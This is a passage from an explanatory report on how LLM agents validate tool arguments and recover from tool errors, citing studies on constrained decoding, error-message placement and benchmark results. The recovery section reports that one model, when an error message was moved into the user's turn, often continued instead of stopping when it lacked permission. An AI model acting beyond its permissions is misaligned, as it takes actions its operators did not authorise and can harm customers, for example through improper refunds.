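Fixed rules are reliable but cover only the first row. The last row includes both branching errors and the hardest parameterisation errors, and a model used to check for them can also make mistakes.

Software can also enforce the schema while the model is writing by blocking any text that would break it, a method called constrained decoding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured its effect on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote every call in a valid format, and the constraint did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 points, but the share that were correct rose by only 5.5. If the whole gain came from the newly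 valid calls, about two thirds of them were still wrong. Without the constraint, those calls would have produced an error that the agent might have noticed.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, similarly found fewer malformed calls but no fewer unsuitable ones when they described tools with schemas instead of prose. Their evidence is weak because they tested one very small model that never completed a task.

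Even a perfect check on arguments would leave most business rules unenforced. Kang and colleagues classified all 121 rules in the three τ²-bench policies by what a program would need to check them. Only 15 could be checked from the arguments of a call that changes records: 14 for the airline, one for telecoms and none for retail. A program can check the two-gigabyte limit on a data top-up this way, but it has to look up whether a bill is overdue. The study counted rules, so it does not show how often agents break each kind.

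### From an error message to a corrected call

Rejecting a bad argument helps only if the agent then sends a good one. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the way an error message reaches the model affects what the model does next.

A November 2026 study of 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters classifies faults by how the agent should respond. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the value after a fault in an argument, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

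The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios. The table shows how often some of the models corrected a faulty argument. The advice in the second and third columns was that the error states what to change and that the agent should call the tool again with the corrected value.

| Model | Error in the tool's reply | Same, with advice | Error and advice in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 100% | 100% |
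| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 100% | 100% |

With the same schema check, Qwen3-8B could therefore correct almost none of its rejected arguments, or all of them. If it corrected almost none, an evaluator who assumed that validation had fixed the arguments and blamed branching for every remaining failure would be badly wrong.

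For temporary faults, the position of the message mattered even more. Qwen3-8B never repeated the call when the error was in the tool's reply, and adding advice raised the rate to only 8%. When the error and advice were both in the user's message, it always repeated the call.

That last arrangement also deleted the failed call from the conversation, which made Llama-3.3-70B much worse at stopping when it lacked permission. It stopped correctly 95% of the time with the original message but only 2% of the time with the new one. As with the permission to stop in DMAIC-Bench, a change that improved one decision made another worse. Keeping the failed call and adding the error and advice as a new user message raised the rate of correct stops to 100%.

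The benefit was smaller in complete tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, software that added such messages raised success after visible errors by 14 points for small models and 11 for larger ones. On a second benchmark, it made no measurable difference. The gains were modest partly because the software had to infer the type of fault from the text, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors.

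Advice to repeat a call can also do harm. If the shop's refund tool times out after paying the customer, a second call may pay them again. Woo and colleagues did not test this, and they recommend such advice only where repeating the call is safe.

### When a wrong value misleads the program

If the agent looks up order 5170 instead of 5107, a program that chooses the branch will issue the same improper refund the agent would have issued, because it applies the rule correctly to the wrong order.

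Comparing the two designs can still be informative. Suppose that 100 orders need escalation and the agent wrongly refunds 20 of them when it chooses the branch itself. In 12 cases it misapplies the rule, and in eight it has looked up the wrong order. If a program takes over the choice and nothing else changes, the eight refunds remain. But if the new design also halves wrong look-ups, only four remain, and the evaluator would attribute 16 refunds to misapplied rules instead of the actual 12. This could happen in practice, since JourneyBench's agents invented fewer values when a program guided them.

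JourneyBench also does not measure how a wrong value can lead to a wrong branch, because its tools return prepared results whatever arguments they receive. The applicant whose credit score changed from 720 to 700 still got the result "good". If a real lender required 710, the tool would have returned a different result, and the program would have sent the application down the wrong branch.

Decisions that depend on recorded values, such as whether an amount exceeds 100, are the safest to give to code. Code can also carry the order number from one call to the next, so that the agent enters it only once. A mistake in that entry would affect every later step, so the number is worth confirming with the customer. A model or a person must interpret conditions that depend on what a customer means, such as whether a complaint still stands, before code can choose the branch.
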